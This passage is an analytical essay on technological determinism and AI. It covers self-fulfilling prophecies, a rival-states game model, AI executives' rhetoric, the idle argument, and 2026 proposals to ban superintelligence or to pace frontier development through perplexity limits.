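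In 2008, the technology scholar Sally Wyatt distinguished this general attitude from "justificatory" determinism, which people use to defend a particular decision. An employer uses it when saying that new software makes redundancies unavoidable. The employer may not believe this, and may have bought the software to cut staff.

AI companies have sometimes argued like this. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* said the technology was worth building because it would lead to a much better world, and because stopping it would be risky and difficult. It gave four reasons for the second claim: the benefits were so large, costs were falling, more developers were joining in, and the technology was part of the path people were already on. The points about costs and developers are ordinary evidence that a ban would be hard to enforce. OpenAI was doing as much as anyone to create the path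 it described, so that point is closer to what Wyatt had in mind.

OpenAI has since described part of that path as optional. In October 2025 it aimed to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. By June 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, it expected AI to do only a significant fraction of its research by then, working with its staff. The Decoder leaves open whether the reasons were technical or social. If they were social, the company was giving up some efficiency for another aim, which a strict normative determinist wouldn't expect. OpenAI's new position is also nearly the opposite of the Mechanize founders' view that full automation is coming whatever anybody wants.

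### How a belief can come true

In a remark that Technology and Society uses as an epigraph, the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen argued that even if technology doesn't drive history, it matters that influential people believe it does. A minister who expects a technology to take over will fund it, train people for it and rewrite the law to suit it, which makes it more likely to take over.

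Merton named the general pattern the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In it, a false belief leads people to act in a way that makes the belief true. His example was a sound bank that failed in 1932 because its depositors heard it was about to fail.

For example, suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It has $20 million in cash, plus loans that will bring in $90 million if it waits for borrowers to repay them, but half as much if it has to sell them in a hurry. The bank is sound, because its $110 million covers what it owes. If depositors withdraw $30 million, it has to sell $20 million of loans for $10 million, and the remaining $70 million of loans just covers the $70 million it still owes. If they withdraw any more, the people at the back of the queue will lose money. A depositor who expects more than 30 per cent of the money to be withdrawn should therefore withdraw too, even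 if the rumour is false.

Dotson describes a slower loop of this kind in American farming. In the mid-twentieth century, powerful people used the new word "agribusiness" to present large industrial farms as the inevitable next stage of agriculture. The idea helped shift farm policy towards subsidies for corporations, which made industrial farming harder to avoid. Dotson sensibly calls the idea only one factor, since tractors and cheap fertiliser would have favoured large farms whatever people called them. To measure the belief's effect, researchers would have to compare places with the same machines but different expectations.

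Whether belief matters as much for AI depends on what rivals stand to gain. In the earlier model of two rival states, each did better by building regardless of what the other did, so its expectations about its rival did not affect its choice.

Suppose instead that the gain from building alone is only 3, not 10, and that the other numbers stay the same:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
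| Hold back | 0 | −14 |
| Build | −1 | −8 |

A state that is sure its rival will hold back now does better by holding back too. But a state that is sure its rival will build had better build. If it thinks the rival will build with probability p, building is the better choice when

−8p − (1 − p) > −14p,

which means p > 1/7. Two governments could both prefer a world without the system and still build it, because each thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the other will. This is a bank run with states in place of depositors. Persuading them that AI is inevitable would be enough to make them build it, and credible inspections might be enough to stop them.

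Some leading developers talk as if they were in the second situation. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise supported an attempt at slowing down, on condition that other countries joined in. These statements are weak evidence because developers give up nothing by promising to join an agreement that nobody has offered.

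Warnings can also start a race. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that uranium might soon make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. Technology and Society presents the letter as the model for later warnings about technology, and as a case in which a warning started the race it warned about. The United States built the bomb to beat Germany, which never made a sustained effort to build one.

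This fits Merton's pattern only in part. The fear of a German bomb never came true, but the belief that somebody could soon build one did, through the efforts of people who held it. The letter also had less effect than its fame suggests. It led at first to a small committee, and a British report in 1941 did more to start the full programme. Still, people who warn that a rival may soon have dangerous AI should expect some of their audience to conclude that they must get it first. Others may try to stop it, as in Jedlička's social singularity, so the expectation alone doesn't determine how people respond.

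### From wording to belief

If belief in inevitability has such effects, it matters who spreads it. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) accuses the heads of the two leading AI companies of doing so. The paper closely examines two essays from autumn 2024, "The Intelligence Age" by Sam Altman of OpenAI and "Machines of Loving Grace" by Amodei. Barkett argues that both essays make artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, look like the next step in history.

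Altman's essay traces history from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age. He writes that the path to this last age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett objects that calling it a path implies a destination that was set before anyone chose to go there. Altman also sums up years of research as "deep learning worked", which leaves out the investors, the rival methods and the decisions. Amodei writes that humanity "was already headed" for democracy and the rule of law, and that AI could help it get there sooner. Barkett argues that such language makes other futures seem outdated without offering any argument against them. Because Altman and Amodei are competitors with very different styles, Barkett attributes their shared language partly to their companies' positions.

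Barkett is convincing about the tone of the essays but less so about what they claim. The path Altman describes depends on human will, whereas a technology with a logic of its own would not. Altman also warns in the same essay that if people don't build enough infrastructure, AI will be scarce and they will fight wars over it. The destination Amodei describes is liberal democracy, not AGI, and his sentence begins "If not inevitably". Saying that "deep learning worked" doesn't imply that it was inevitable, just as a doctor can say that penicillin worked without thinking that its discovery was bound to happen.

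Barkett acknowledges that the paper also has no evidence about how readers received the essays. A prophecy is self-fulfilling only if people believe it and act on it, so Barkett has found at most the first step.

Other writing from OpenAI has the same mixture. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. This makes a new technology sound a bit like something that arrives without anyone deciding it should. In fact, most American farms had no electricity until the federal government began lending money for rural power lines in the 1930s, because private companies had seen little profit in serving them. But Altman and Pachocki also call for an international body that could slow the most advanced AI development, so they evidently think people can influence its pace.

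In Technology and Society, the historian G. Pascal Zachary draws a similar inference about Senator Bernie Sanders, who said in a video from October 2025 that AI and robotics were going to have "a transformative impact on our country and the world". Zachary calls this view of AI "wholly deterministic", because it presents AI as a force acting on people from outside. Yet he also reports that Sanders went on to propose a 32-hour working week without loss of pay, and higher taxes on the wealthy to fund health care for everyone, and that Sanders insists the outcome is not inevitable.

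Sanders was making a strong version of the shaping claim, which doesn't commit anyone to the autonomy claim. People can predict that a river will flood their town and still build a levee. Zachary's point about the remedies is better, because a shorter working week adapts society to AI and leaves the companies free to build what they like. Dotson's citizens would expect a government to behave in roughly this way. This criticism was fair to the video, but it no longer fits Sanders, who in 2026 proposed a moratorium on new data centres and then a ban on superintelligence.

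What people say about AI is therefore a poor guide to whether they are determinists. Someone may describe a pressure as very strong without believing it is irresistible, or may call it irresistible because that is convenient. Whether they act as if policy matters is better evidence.

### Can a determinist urge a pause?

Sanders could be a determinist and simply inconsistent. An ancient puzzle called the idle argument, which Cicero recorded, seems to show that any determinist who recommends action is inconsistent. Applied to AI, it runs like this:

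1. Either AI will cause a catastrophe or it won't, and the outcome is already fixed.
2. If it will, efforts to prevent the catastrophe are useless.
3. If it won't, efforts to prevent it are unnecessary.
4. So there is no point in making any effort.

The original version was about a sick man who wonders whether to call a doctor. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate, replied that the man's recovery and his calling the doctor might be fated together. If he recovers because the doctor treated him, calling the doctor was not unnecessary, so the third step fails. The second step fails too. If a catastrophe is going to happen, nothing people actually do will prevent it, but something else they could have done might have prevented it.

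The argument confuses the claim that catastrophe is certain, P(catastrophe) = 1, with the claim that it is certain whatever people choose, P(catastrophe | h) = 1 for every set of choices h. The first claim can be true because everyone is certain to make bad choices. Only the second implies that people's choices make no difference to whether catastrophe happens.

Chrysippus's reply works for anyone who thinks that every event has causes and that human decisions are among them. It doesn't help a hard technological determinist, who claims that those decisions make little or no difference. Such a person can't consistently expect a pause to prevent the outcome. They might still want one for the extra years if, like the founders of Mechanize, they are determinists about whether AI arrives but not about when.

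The other forms of determinism involve no contradiction. Soft determinists can think that a pause would be difficult but worth attempting, which is roughly the position of Yudkowsky and Soares when they call for a halt. People who hold the unintended-consequence view can want time to learn what AI does. Normative determinists perhaps have the best reason to speak up, because they think technology will keep looking autonomous until people change what they value.

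Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers build and test their systems and on how societies govern them. Amodei rejects the view, held by some people, that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. This view is a milder version of the idle argument. If the odds were fixed, building AI carefully would be pointless, but people could still choose not to build it.

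In the essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI both "infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states might build it first and that it will do a great deal of good. If stopping depends on what each developer expects the others to do, then the head of a leading company makes it a little less feasible by calling it infeasible. The claim could still be correct, and Amodei doesn't treat the speed of development as fixed, since he wants to reduce it.

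### Bans, limits and brakes

By the autumn of 2026, senior people in Congress and at the leading companies were proposing ways to stop or slow AI. They all assumed that governments or developers can steer it, but that isn't evidence that they are right, since Congress also once banned alcohol and many people kept drinking.

The most drastic proposal, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, came in September. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced AI development would stop until a new federal agency had rules in place. Companies that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law. When its sponsors announced it, Axios'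 *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support it would get.

The bill seems to have been written with competition in mind, since it would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties and export controls. But Congress can bind only the United States. In the two-state model, a law like this would remove one side's option to build. That would prevent a race if the other side had been building mainly out of fear, but not if it wanted the advantage for itself.

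In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes slowing AI development without stopping it. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he thinks that by 2026 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits agreed by companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to only the first step. The other two depend on other parties agreeing, and Amodei admits that some steps may be much harder than others.

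On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that "we must make deliberate choices about the kind of world we want to build", which is very different from the language of 2023. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious labs don't fall behind, and says that its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

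The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If L is the average loss (in natural logarithms), the perplexity is

e^L.

A model with a perplexity of 8 has, on average, the same uncertainty about the next piece of text as a choice between eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would bar labs from going below a set perplexity until they had met the conditions.

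Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, whose work on scaling laws helped to make loss a standard measure, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that loss reflects only the first stage of training. It doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable. Labs could also game it easily, and it would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

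Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, finds that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capability rose about 52 per cent as fast as they did for the best downloadable models overall. The plausible range is 35 to 75 per cent. If the most advanced AI behaves similarly, progress that now takes a year would take nearly two under a strict limit (1/0.52 ≈ 1.9). Ivanov treats this as the most a limit could achieve, because labs would shift their effort to whatever it left unrestricted. Ivanov also isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models at all. The estimate suggests that people could slow AI progress this way but not stop it.

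A good measure would still need somebody to enforce it. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a similar problem about Amodei's first essay. Karpf agrees that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and that regulation can change what companies find profitable, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, especially under the guidance of a company that is winning the race and preparing to go public. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but so far the companies have proposed the limits and the way to measure them, and they still decide whether to comply.
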